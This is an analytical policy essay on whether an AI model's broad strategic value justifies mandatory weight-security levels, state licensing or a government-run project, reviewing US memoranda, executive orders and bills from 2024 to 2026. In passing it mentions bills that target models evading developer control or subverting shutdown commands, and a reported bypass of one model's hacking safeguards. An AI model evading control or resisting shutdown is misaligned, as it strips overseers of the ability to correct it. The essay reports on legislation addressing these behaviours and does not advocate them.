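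The 10 percent figure is an example, not a measurement. RAND's experts gave very different estimates of how much the most demanding measures would reduce productivity. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen's list of what companies would have to do includes isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access to sensitive information, which could slow model improvement. Thiergart thought that copying the government's strictest methods of dividing up information would have "prohibitive productivity costs". At a 30 percent slowdown, all the required reductions in the table triple. Protecting against repeated thefts would then require a reduction of 84 percentage points, which it is hard to believe any security program could achieve.

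A slowdown to reach SL5 can be worthwhile even if SL5 usually fails against a state's highest-priority operations, though some experts would say the slowdown might then achieve nothing. Suppose such an operation has a 90 percent chance of success against SL3 and a 60 percent chance against SL5. SL5 then lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, which is enough to justify a 10 percent slowdown in the last two rows of the table. Delay also helps, because China gains only a quarter as much from stealing an ordinary model if SL5 holds up the theft by four months.

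If the most pessimistic experts are right that no system would significantly hinder such an operation, the reduction is close to zero and the slowdown is wasted. Public evidence can't settle whether they are right, because states keep most of their best operations secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

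### Whether "broad advantage" can fix a security level

"Broad advantage" can show that SL3 is too low, because the likely thieves are states, but it can't by itself determine whether a model needs SL4 or SL5. That depends on whether a state would make the theft one of its few top priorities, and a model can be useful in almost every field without being worth that much effort. Broad usefulness also doesn't show that the protection would preserve more of the lead than it would lose.

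An official can fill these gaps with measurements. She could require SL4 for any model that halves the cost of work in most of the fields that matter to a rival, provided that the slowdown is modest and spies are likely to return for the model's successors. The company could still sell access under SL4. For SL5, she should ask for evidence that a theft would do lasting damage, such as a finding that the model greatly speeds up AI research. SL5 would probably take the model off the market, so general usefulness is, if anything, a reason to hesitate before requiring SL5.

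These rules are specific enough that two officials could apply them to the same test results and agree, although someone would have to justify the numbers in them. Existing frameworks don't set such rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice of level to others, as RAND did for weights. The SL5 standard applies to whichever models a company designates, so two companies with equally capable models could both comply while only one protected its model at SL5.

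## How the United States government set its priorities, 2024 to 2026

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. President Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026, three days after signing an executive order on advanced AI models. These documents are instructions to federal agencies, and neither president used them to require AI companies to meet a particular level of security. But each president had to say which AI matters to national security and why, so the documents are good evidence of how far the government has accepted the argument from general advantage.

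### What Biden set out to protect

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) gives broad reasons for staying ahead in AI. American leadership would make new military and intelligence applications possible, help the economy grow and protect the country from strategic surprise. Biden expected general-purpose models to replace many of the specialized tools that agencies used. He warned that the country could lose ground to its competitors, a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's about a decisive advantage.

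Section 3.2 of the memorandum, on espionage, says that foreign states "almost certainly" want to take the results of American AI research and use them for their own security. It lists their methods as research collaborations, investment schemes, disloyal insiders and cyber espionage. Biden made it US policy to protect the AI work of companies, universities and nonprofits in order to "maintain a lead in foundational capabilities". A model could contribute to that lead without being dangerous, so the purpose of section 3.2 is to preserve general advantage.

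Biden gave agencies three main tasks under this policy:

- Within 90 days, White House and intelligence officials would review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes, so that agencies got better at identifying foreign spying on American AI and on related industries such as chipmaking.
- Within 180 days, intelligence agencies and several departments would identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways for foreigners to disrupt or compromise them. They would then work to reduce those risks.
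- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals for security risks, would consider whether a deal gave foreigners access to valuable AI secrets.

The government would also help companies and universities protect themselves where necessary. Section 3.2 doesn't require anything of the companies.

The same memorandum called attracting foreign AI specialists a national security priority, because the American lead depended on them. This complicates the case for state-grade security, because strict vetting could keep some of them out. Biden asked for appropriate vetting, but the memorandum gives no guidance on how much talent the country should give up for better security.

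### Critical technical artifacts

The White House memorandum introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that "would substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" if someone other than the developer had it. Under today's methods, a trained model's weights count, and its training data and code sometimes do. The definition allows for future kinds of AI that depend on something else.

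This test is a sensible way to decide which of a company's files to guard, because it measures how much a thief would save in getting a model's abilities. But officials can't use it to decide which models to guard, because it doesn't depend on whether those abilities matter. The weights of a spam filter qualify, since copying them is much cheaper than training a new filter. Section 3.2 adds that the government is worried about "powerful AI capabilities", but the memorandum doesn't define "powerful".

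Algorithmic secrets fit the definition of a critical technical artifact less well, because such an artifact usually belongs to one model or a group of related models, while a good training method may work for many. Biden dealt with this by listing training techniques and algorithmic improvements separately when he told the investment committee what to look for.

Outputs that a rival collects for distillation are another hard case. They might count as a critical technical artifact, but a company can't keep its model's outputs secret because it sells them to customers.

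Foreign investment review can close only one route to these secrets. Suppose a fund backed by a foreign government offers to buy a tenth of an AI company in a deal that includes a board seat and regular technical briefings. The committee could object to the briefings or to the whole deal. It can do nothing about a hacker, a disloyal engineer or a customer who distills the model.

### Defining a frontier model by overall ability

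Section 7 defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance". Officials would judge this by widely accepted public benchmarks, or by similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities. The definition is based on general capability and does not mention any dangerous skill.

Two officials applying this standard could reach different decisions, because it doesn't name a benchmark or specify how close to the best a model must be. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the record is 174 and GPT-6 Astra scores 169. A cutoff three points below the record would exclude GPT-6 Astra, while a cutoff 14 points below would include models about a year behind the best.

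The definition is also relative, so some model always meets it. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it, though even Aschenbrenner saw little danger in its theft. A relative definition can identify the best models of the day without showing when models become strategic.

Section 3.2, the part about espionage, doesn't use the term "frontier AI model" at all. The term does most of its work in section 3.3, which is about testing. Biden told the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers would look for specific hazards:

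- help with cyberattacks;
- help with developing biological or chemical weapons;
- malicious behavior that the model carries out by itself;
- the ability to automate the development of other models with these abilities.

The National Security Agency (NSA) would build classified tests of cyber ability, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks. The government therefore used general ability to choose which models it wanted to test, and tested them for particular dangers.

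The one exception was Biden's instruction to the institute to develop or recommend ways of measuring ability in science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning, where these were likely to affect national security or public safety. An official could have used such measurements to set a general-capability threshold, but the memorandum attached no consequence to a high score. Even if the institute found that a model could significantly harm public safety, its task was to send the finding and any recommendations to the developer.

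The memorandum therefore protected AI for its general value and tested it for particular dangers. It didn't require better security for a model that proved very good at hacking, and protection under section 3.2 didn't depend on any test. This was reasonable for the kind of help Biden offered, because an agency can warn any company about a spy without first testing the company's model. But SL4 security is far too expensive to give to any company without such a test.

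### The "top-tier intelligence priority"

The public text of NSM-25 orders only a review of intelligence priorities, with recommendations. The phrase "top-tier intelligence priority", applied to espionage against AI companies, comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), published alongside the memorandum. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) reported on the day of its release that the memorandum itself made such espionage a top priority, and people often cite NSM-25 for this.

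The fact sheet may still be right. The designation might be in the memorandum's classified annex, or the White House may have been confident of what the review would recommend.

The fact sheet also describes the priority narrowly, as collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the American AI sector, and says agencies would give developers timely information to help them keep their inventions secure. Knowing which group is trying to break in can help a company defend itself better, but it doesn't help the company decide whether its newest model needs SL3 or SL4.

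### What agencies carried out

The first deadline in section 3.2 fell on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump took office, and the second in April. Trump left the memorandum formally in force for another 16 months. It is hard to tell whether his officials finished the review or the supply chain list, because intelligence priorities are classified and Biden hadn't asked for either document to be public. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a short-lived export control on model weights.

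In November 2024 the federal government set up a task force of experts from across its agencies to test AI for national security risks, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. CIO Dive reports that the agreements build on earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that CAISI can test models before and after their release.

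Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a White House directive curbed CAISI in June, as concern about hacking and biological weapons was growing. That same month, Trump gave the most important decision about advanced models to the NSA rather than CAISI.

### Choosing models by cyber ability

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the process began in April, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking.

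The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' cyber ability. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials. The order doesn't mention general ability as a criterion, despite using the word "frontier".

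The Center for American Progress describes covered models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This is a common definition of a frontier model and resembles Biden's, but the order uses a different definition, which can cover different models.

| Model | Frontier model under NSM-25? | Covered under the 2026 order? |
|---|---|---|
| One of the best at most things, including hacking | Yes | Probably |
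| One of the best overall, but poor at hacking | Yes | Probably not |
| Good at hacking and little else | No | Possibly |
| The best hacker of two years ago, now far behind | No | Yes, if it reached the level and the level hasn't risen |

The second row is realistic because the Chinese model Kimi K3 had roughly this mix of strengths and weaknesses. A similar American model might be very useful to a rival's economy and armed forces, and the order might not cover it.

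Developers can choose whether to take part. A developer may ask the government whether a model is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing.

Trump named the theft of American intellectual property among the order's general concerns, but a model that reaches the cyber threshold gets no added protection for its weights. The order's requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the access that a company gives the government, not to the company's own storage. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Designating a model is mainly meant to give defenders a head start on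 attackers. A general-capability threshold for security would have the opposite emphasis, because it would limit who can access the weights.

Having one person decide from one set of tests keeps officials from interpreting "near-AGI" differently, but nobody outside the process can check the decision. The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, because companies could train their models on them and rivals could learn what the NSA looks for. It has less reason to hide what kind of score meets the threshold. A company can't plan for the threshold without knowing roughly where it is, and would need years of warning if the government ever required SL4 for models that reach it. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which might solve this for the companies they choose to tell.

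### Help for willing companies

Trump dealt with theft more directly three days later in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25. The memorandum is mostly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and its stated goal is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. This is close to Aschenbrenner's language, but the memorandum contains no argument that a lead in AI would be decisive. In its account, the advantage would come largely from adoption, which fits the evidence that armed forces gain more from using a technology well than from inventing it.

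The defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director had 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" AI companies. Government Executive (2026) reported that the memorandum focuses heavily on preventing foreign adversaries from stealing, copying or compromising American models, including by distillation. The help could include:

- sharing intelligence about threats and running joint exercises in attacking AI systems;
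- helping companies to vet their staff;
- security research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centers;
- technical support like that given to defense contractors.

A company that already wants state-grade security may benefit more from help with vetting and research than from an order to improve. But the memorandum does nothing about companies that don't want that security, so the tragedy of the commons Aschenbrenner describes would remain.

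Companies may also hesitate to let a department look through their personnel files and data centers if they are in a dispute with it. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration has been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the company's contract. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, to the extent the law allows. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on.

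Government contracts could make some of the security compulsory. In its summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's main principles into contract terms, including assurance, which covers the confidentiality and integrity of AI systems. But a contract for a model on a military network may not cover another copy of the same weights on the company's commercial servers, which a thief could steal instead.

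The push for adoption could create more copies of model weights to guard. Trump wants agencies to get the newest models quickly, and he ordered them to set up exchanges for sharing data and models among several secure networks. If agencies hold the weights themselves, each place that stores them needs the same protection as the developer's own storage. NSPM-11 calls for baseline security practices for the national security agencies, but not for AI companies.

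The memorandum also changes what intelligence agencies look for. The 2024 fact sheet emphasized foreign operations against American AI, but Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize foreign AI itself, including the technology, its uses and the policies behind it, where these threaten American security or competitiveness. Such intelligence could help an official estimate how much a rival would gain from a theft, because public tests can't measure a model that a foreign government keeps secret.

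NSPM-11 defines 11 terms, including "steerability" and "chain of command", but it doesn't define a frontier model or a critical technical artifact. The partnerships are for "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies". Two officials could easily disagree about whether that includes an eight-month-old model, though this matters little while the help is voluntary.

### What the 2026 orders had produced

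An official said on August 3 that the White House had finished the framework for covered models by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff went over the framework with invited companies the next day and that the White House didn't plan to publish it. The companies in the room agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

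Outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed this among the unanswered questions on October 13. The classified tests explain only part of the secrecy. The order doesn't require the White House either to publish the framework or to keep it secret.

The government had also started restricting models before the framework was due. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and OpenAI got approval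 for a broad launch in early July.

These actions didn't follow directly from the June documents. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government* notes that neither the order nor NSPM-11 mentions export controls. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that export law gave the department a sound basis for restricting Anthropic's models, partly because the government had dropped the export-control category for model weights along with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group very critical of Trump, argues that the restrictions and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system.

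The episode provides little evidence about a general threshold. Alarm about Mythos centered on hacking, and the restrictions limited who could use the models without requiring Anthropic or OpenAI to guard the weights better. The cyber threshold can't explain the episode's timing, since officials had until the start of August to set it.

The security partnerships were due by October 3. NSPM-11 doesn't tell agencies to announce them, so they may exist without public notice. The NSA and two other agencies did publish an advisory on distillation in September, which is one public piece of work in this area. The poor security ratings that OpenAI and Anthropic received in December show how much work the partnerships would have to do. They aren't evidence that the partnerships failed, because two months is far too short to build the missing defenses.

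### The July 2026 hearing

On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on threats to the country 25 years after the September 11 attacks. The committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) explains that the hearing was part of a yearlong review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. Espionage against AI companies was one of several subjects.

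Witnesses before Congress thought the government was doing too little about spying on US AI labs. In Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that if you worked for China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind because counterterrorism had for years taken resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies.

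Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, agreed that private companies were now important targets. He also criticized the Trump administration for easing limits on chip exports to China and wanted much more aggressive action against smuggling. That advice fits the estimate of what a thief gains, since China needs chips to use a stolen model widely.

This testimony supports the premise that a capable state will try hard to steal from AI companies. The witnesses have worked inside the government under three presidents, and they broadly agreed. But Defense One doesn't report that any of them described a confirmed theft of model weights. Its main examples are older thefts of military aircraft data and recent accusations of distillation. Cilluffo's argument was also about companies rather than models. An intelligence service may want research plans, training methods and staff lists as much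 as weights, so officials can't use the threat he described to determine which models need SL4.

Defense One pointed out that Trump's recent orders on quantum computing give the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific duties in protecting research from foreign spies, but AI has no equivalent counterintelligence framework. NSPM-11 is addressed to the FBI's director, among others, yet the FBI isn't one of the agencies told to build the security partnerships. This is strange because the FBI leads efforts to catch foreign spies inside the United States.

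### Which kind of threshold the government has adopted

| | NSM-25 (2024) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Keeping a lead in AI, and testing for hazards | Cyberattacks | Adoption by the military and intelligence agencies |
| Models selected | Frontier models, for testing only | Models above a secret level of cyber ability | "Most cutting-edge" technologies, undefined |
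| Result for companies | Voluntary tests and offers of help | Voluntary early access for the government | Voluntary help with security |
| Required security for weights | None | None | None |

On the public evidence, the only threshold the government has adopted is for a single hazard. Both presidents cited general advantage as a reason to protect American AI, but neither set a level of general ability above which the protection must be stronger. The classified annexes might set such a level, but it would be hard to enforce on companies that hadn't been told about it.

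Models that are good at most things are often good at hacking too, so the current policy's cyber threshold may well cover most of the models that matter without a separate general threshold. It would still need a security requirement to protect those models. It would also miss a model like Kimi K3, or one whose developer deliberately left hacking out of its training to avoid the designation.

Two administrations accepted some version of the general-advantage argument, and neither turned it into a security requirement. This gives some support to critics who call general advantage too vague to set such requirements. But the administrations may have had other reasons, such as cost, opposition from companies and the limits of a president's legal powers. Trump also ruled out using his order to create mandatory licensing.

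NSM-25 contained much of what an official would need to write a general rule. Its definition of critical technical artifacts identifies the files to guard, and the measurements it ordered of science, programming and reasoning could have served as the test. The official would have to add a fixed score, a security level and a date. The government has some of the expertise to choose that score, since CAISI already estimates how far Chinese models are behind American ones. It would also need the legal power to make companies comply, which neither memorandum could create.

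## Deciding whether the threshold justifies state intervention

When a new model crosses the agreed threshold, officials still have to decide how far the state may go. Taking over a company needs a much stronger justification than warning it about a spy, because a takeover deprives the owners of their property and leaves the country with one fewer independent developer. The table lists five interventions in order of how coercive they are.

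| Intervention | What officials must show first | Does general advantage show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing intelligence | Foreign spies have a reason to target the company | Yes |
| Voluntary help | The public gains enough from better security to pay for part of it | Yes |
| Mandatory security standards | The company will do too little by itself, and theft would cost the country more than protection | Partly |
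| Licensing | Releasing the model would do harm that guarding the weights can't prevent | Mostly no |
| A government-run project | Companies can't protect the model even under binding standards, the state can, and someone can keep the state in check | No |

### Help that companies can refuse

Officials need little evidence before they offer a company help, because the company can turn it down and a mistake wastes only public money. A vague threshold therefore does little harm when the state is only offering help. For example, little is lost if an agency warns a company about hackers and the company's model turns out to be unremarkable.

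*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind. The federal government would write guidance on countering distillation and bring companies together to work on cyber defense. One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. This argument relies only on economic advantage, and it is enough to justify a bill that offers advice.

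Voluntary promises also compel very little, so they don't solve the tragedy of the commons that Aschenbrenner described. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies committed to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

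### Binding security standards

General advantage helps explain why a government might have to require security. If a rival steals a model, much of the loss falls on the country, while the company pays the whole cost of preventing the theft. Governments make factories treat their waste for a similar reason. But a model's usefulness doesn't show that the required measures would work or be worth slowing research for.

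Illinois has gone further than the federal government. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large frontier developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. That wording doesn't specify which thieves a company has to stop, so one inspector might accept SL2 and another might insist on SL4.

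Congress may override the Illinois law with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July that would set national rules. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments vary with the size of the developer. A developer's size is easy to check, but it doesn't identify which of its models a foreign state would want.

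Senators have discussed a broader duty, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Guarding model weights could be one of those steps, but the argument from general economic and military advantage would be relevant to this duty only if "harm" included a rival's economic or military gain.

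### Licensing and blocking orders

A licensing system lets the state decide whether a company may train, release or export a model. General advantage is usually a reason to grant the license. A company can sell access to a model while keeping the weights, so a release benefits American businesses without giving the weights to a rival. The more useful the model is, the more those businesses lose from a delay. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits the government placed on new models in June threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

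The main exception is a company that wants to publish its weights, because publication gives them to every rival. General advantage could justify requiring a license to publish, at least until an equally good open model exists. It could also justify some limits on foreign customers who might distill the model.

The 2026 bills that would let the government stop a model rely mostly on hazards:

- The American AI Security Act would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.
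- A bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported.
- Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

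General advantage counts for little in Anthropic's draft bill, which would let the state stop a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If a disloyal employee were about to copy a model, and the theft would lose the country $200 billion in advantage, the loss would be 200 times the draft's $1 billion limit. It still wouldn't qualify, because a lost lead isn't one of the three listed dangers.

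The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. A model's broad usefulness would therefore count against intervention, much as the commercial value of fast computers was once a reason to allow their export.

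Critics pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim thinks the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, although he praises its provisions on company security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

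One bill does use general capability as its threshold. Sanders and Casar introduced it in September 2026, and their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks. The ban would also cover AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who tried to get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist.

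This definition is about as vague as "near-AGI". Claude Fable 5.2 matched freelancers on many projects but fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, so prosecutors could disagree about whether its range was broad. Such vagueness would only cause disputes over SL4, but it could invalidate this bill, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids.

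Reason magazine reported in November that the bill also outlaws systems with listed "precursor" traits. A list is easier to apply than the general definition if each trait is specific enough to test. The summary names two abilities that the new AI agency would have companies remove: subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Testers could check for each of these hazards separately.

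Sanders and Casar are concerned with much the same level of AI ability as Aschenbrenner, but he wants the country to build such AI and guard it, while they want nobody to build it. Even a perfectly clear threshold wouldn't settle which position is right.

In June, the government tried something close to licensing, without a published standard, by putting export controls on Mythos and Fable. According to Mills, it did so because of a reported way around the models' safeguards against hacking, and the controls applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, which Mills takes as evidence that the government can act on security grounds and reverse course quickly. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks relayed by PYMNTS.

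The episode also raised the question of legal authority. Just Security argues that Trump's June executive order could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress. If courts treat a model's code or outputs as protected speech, a licensing law would also need clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge. The James Madison Institute objects more generally that any point of regulatory control will become a tool of political power for whoever inherits it. It prefers voluntary testing before release, which requires no new law.

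### The case for a government-run project

Aschenbrenner thought companies could stop ordinary economic espionage by themselves, but not a state that made stealing AGI its first priority. A security expert he cited believed that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of such theft below 10 percent. A government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centers like military bases and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack.

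These are good reasons for the government to be involved, but they don't show that the government has to run the project. Aschenbrenner's own standard for security was the B-21 bomber, which a private company, Northrop Grumman, designs and builds under government contracts and secrecy rules. An AI company could accept clearances, inspections and guards on similar terms and still manage its own research.

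*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) studies a state project in more detail. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, special forces operators and former government hackers. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and that the United States would have no lead until it secured them.

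One argument for state intervention is that secure chips and buildings take years to prepare, and companies have little reason to pay for them before anyone feels the military consequences of superintelligence. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger but expected no serious punishment for weak security, while falling behind would lose them the race. If that guess is right, it is a strong argument for binding standards with real penalties, but a weaker one for a government takeover, because Congress hasn't tried such penalties yet.

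Harris and Harris also argued that China might know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does, because American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies. Requiring OpenAI to report its progress to the government would address this without changing who owns the company.

The most alarming evidence is hard to check. In an investigation that ended in early 2024, company insiders said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If so, the thefts didn't eliminate the American lead, because China was still six to nine months behind in late 2026. China may have kept stolen models secret, or the insiders may have been wrong. Either way, their claim doesn't show that losing a model's weights eliminates the lead.

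### The case against a government-run project

A state project is attractive if a model would let the United States overpower China, but such a model might also let whoever controls the project overpower Congress, the courts and the opposition. Harris and Harris acknowledge this danger and want safeguards modeled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group can use superintelligence unchecked. They also want a plan for eventually sharing its benefits with the public. But the nuclear chain of command controls a weapon that presidents almost never use. Thousands of offices would use a general model every day, and overseers would find it much harder to review each use.

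Private ownership concentrates power too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left in the hands of oligarchs. This argument for public control doesn't depend on the threat of Chinese espionage. Still, having several companies subject to the same law would divide ownership more than a single national project would.

Governments also lose secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. These failures make a theft risk below 10 percent look optimistic, though they don't show that companies would do better.

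A project might slow research as well. Suppose binding standards slow it by 10 percent for a year and leave a top-priority theft with a 60 percent chance of success, while a state project slows it by 30 percent. How much safer the project has to be depends on what a thief would take:

- If China would steal an automated researcher and gain from it for three years, each 10 percent of slowdown has to lower the chance of theft by 12.5 points. The project is worth the extra slowdown if it brings the chance below 35 percent.
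- If China would steal every new model for a year, but none could do AI research, each 10 percent has to buy about 28 points. The project then has to bring the chance down to about 4 percent.

Aschenbrenner's expert might be right about the first case, but hardly any security program could meet the standard in the second. A model's general usefulness is therefore not enough to justify the project, even on security grounds, though its ability to speed up AI research might be.

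The slowdown might not happen. Tadepalli's formula implies that a project with the combined computing power of three equal companies and a research staff the size of one of theirs would make software progress 64 percent faster than any of them alone. That would more than make up for a 30 percent slowdown. But the formula doesn't account for the loss of competition or of researchers who couldn't get a clearance or wouldn't work for the government.

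### Whether calling AI decisive starts the race

In international relations scholarship, "securitization" means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept measures they would normally reject. For example, terrorism led to detention without trial and road accidents did not, even though road accidents kill far more Americans.

Some critics think Aschenbrenner does this with AI and helps create the race he describes. If American leaders declare that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, Chinese leaders may decide that they must not come second and spend more on data centers and spies. Americans may then take the spending as proof that they were right. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor that did not exist. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied ten threats to humanity, including nuclear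 weapons and climate change, and concluded that great powers tended to fail when they put national survival ahead of the shared danger. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Aschenbrenner's reasoning partly supports the objection. He thought China's leaders had not yet grasped AGI's importance and so had not begun their most extreme efforts to steal it, which gave American companies time to improve their security. A famous book that calls AGI decisive, or an official proposal for a Manhattan Project, could shorten that time.

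The usual reply is that rivals will act regardless of what Americans say. Harris and Harris cite Chinese infrastructure commitments worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power, and conclude that the race has already begun. China also has a long record of industrial espionage. This evidence shows that China would compete and steal regardless of American rhetoric, which is enough to justify better security, but it doesn't show that China would try equally hard. The effect of that rhetoric is hard to estimate because the United States was restricting China's access to chips during the same years.

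The objection is much weaker against security standards than against a state project. Protecting a model's weights doesn't threaten another country, and even critics of Aschenbrenner's rhetoric accept better cybersecurity as ordinary policy. But Harris and Harris want a national project to be part of an effort to disrupt adversaries' similar projects. A Chinese official who read their proposal would have good reason to expect sabotage and to prepare to sabotage American projects in return.

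### Whether broad value has a limit

Many technologies besides AI have broad economic and military value. Engines, electricity and container shipping raised output in many industries and helped armies fight. The US-China Commission applied similar reasoning to quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. If broad value were enough to justify a takeover, a government could take over almost any company that became successful enough. Setting a minimum value would exclude small companies, but a large chipmaker or drug company could still exceed it.

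Defenders of intervention could limit it to cases where the technology changes the balance between states too fast for ordinary lawmaking, the damage would be irreversible, and no milder measure would work.

The test could be limited to technologies that change the economic or military balance quickly. This would exclude electricity, which took decades to transform industry, and most of the economic case for AI, since businesses take years to adopt a new model. It would still cover hacking and AI research, which could change the balance within months. But speed alone is too weak a limit. Covid vaccines went from design to public use in less than a year, and that didn't justify nationalizing the companies that made them.

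Officials should ask whether the theft of a model would do lasting damage. The fact that nobody can take back copied weights doesn't settle this, because the same is true of any stolen trade secret. The damage could last if the model were an automated researcher, but not if it were an ordinary model that the rival would soon have matched anyway.

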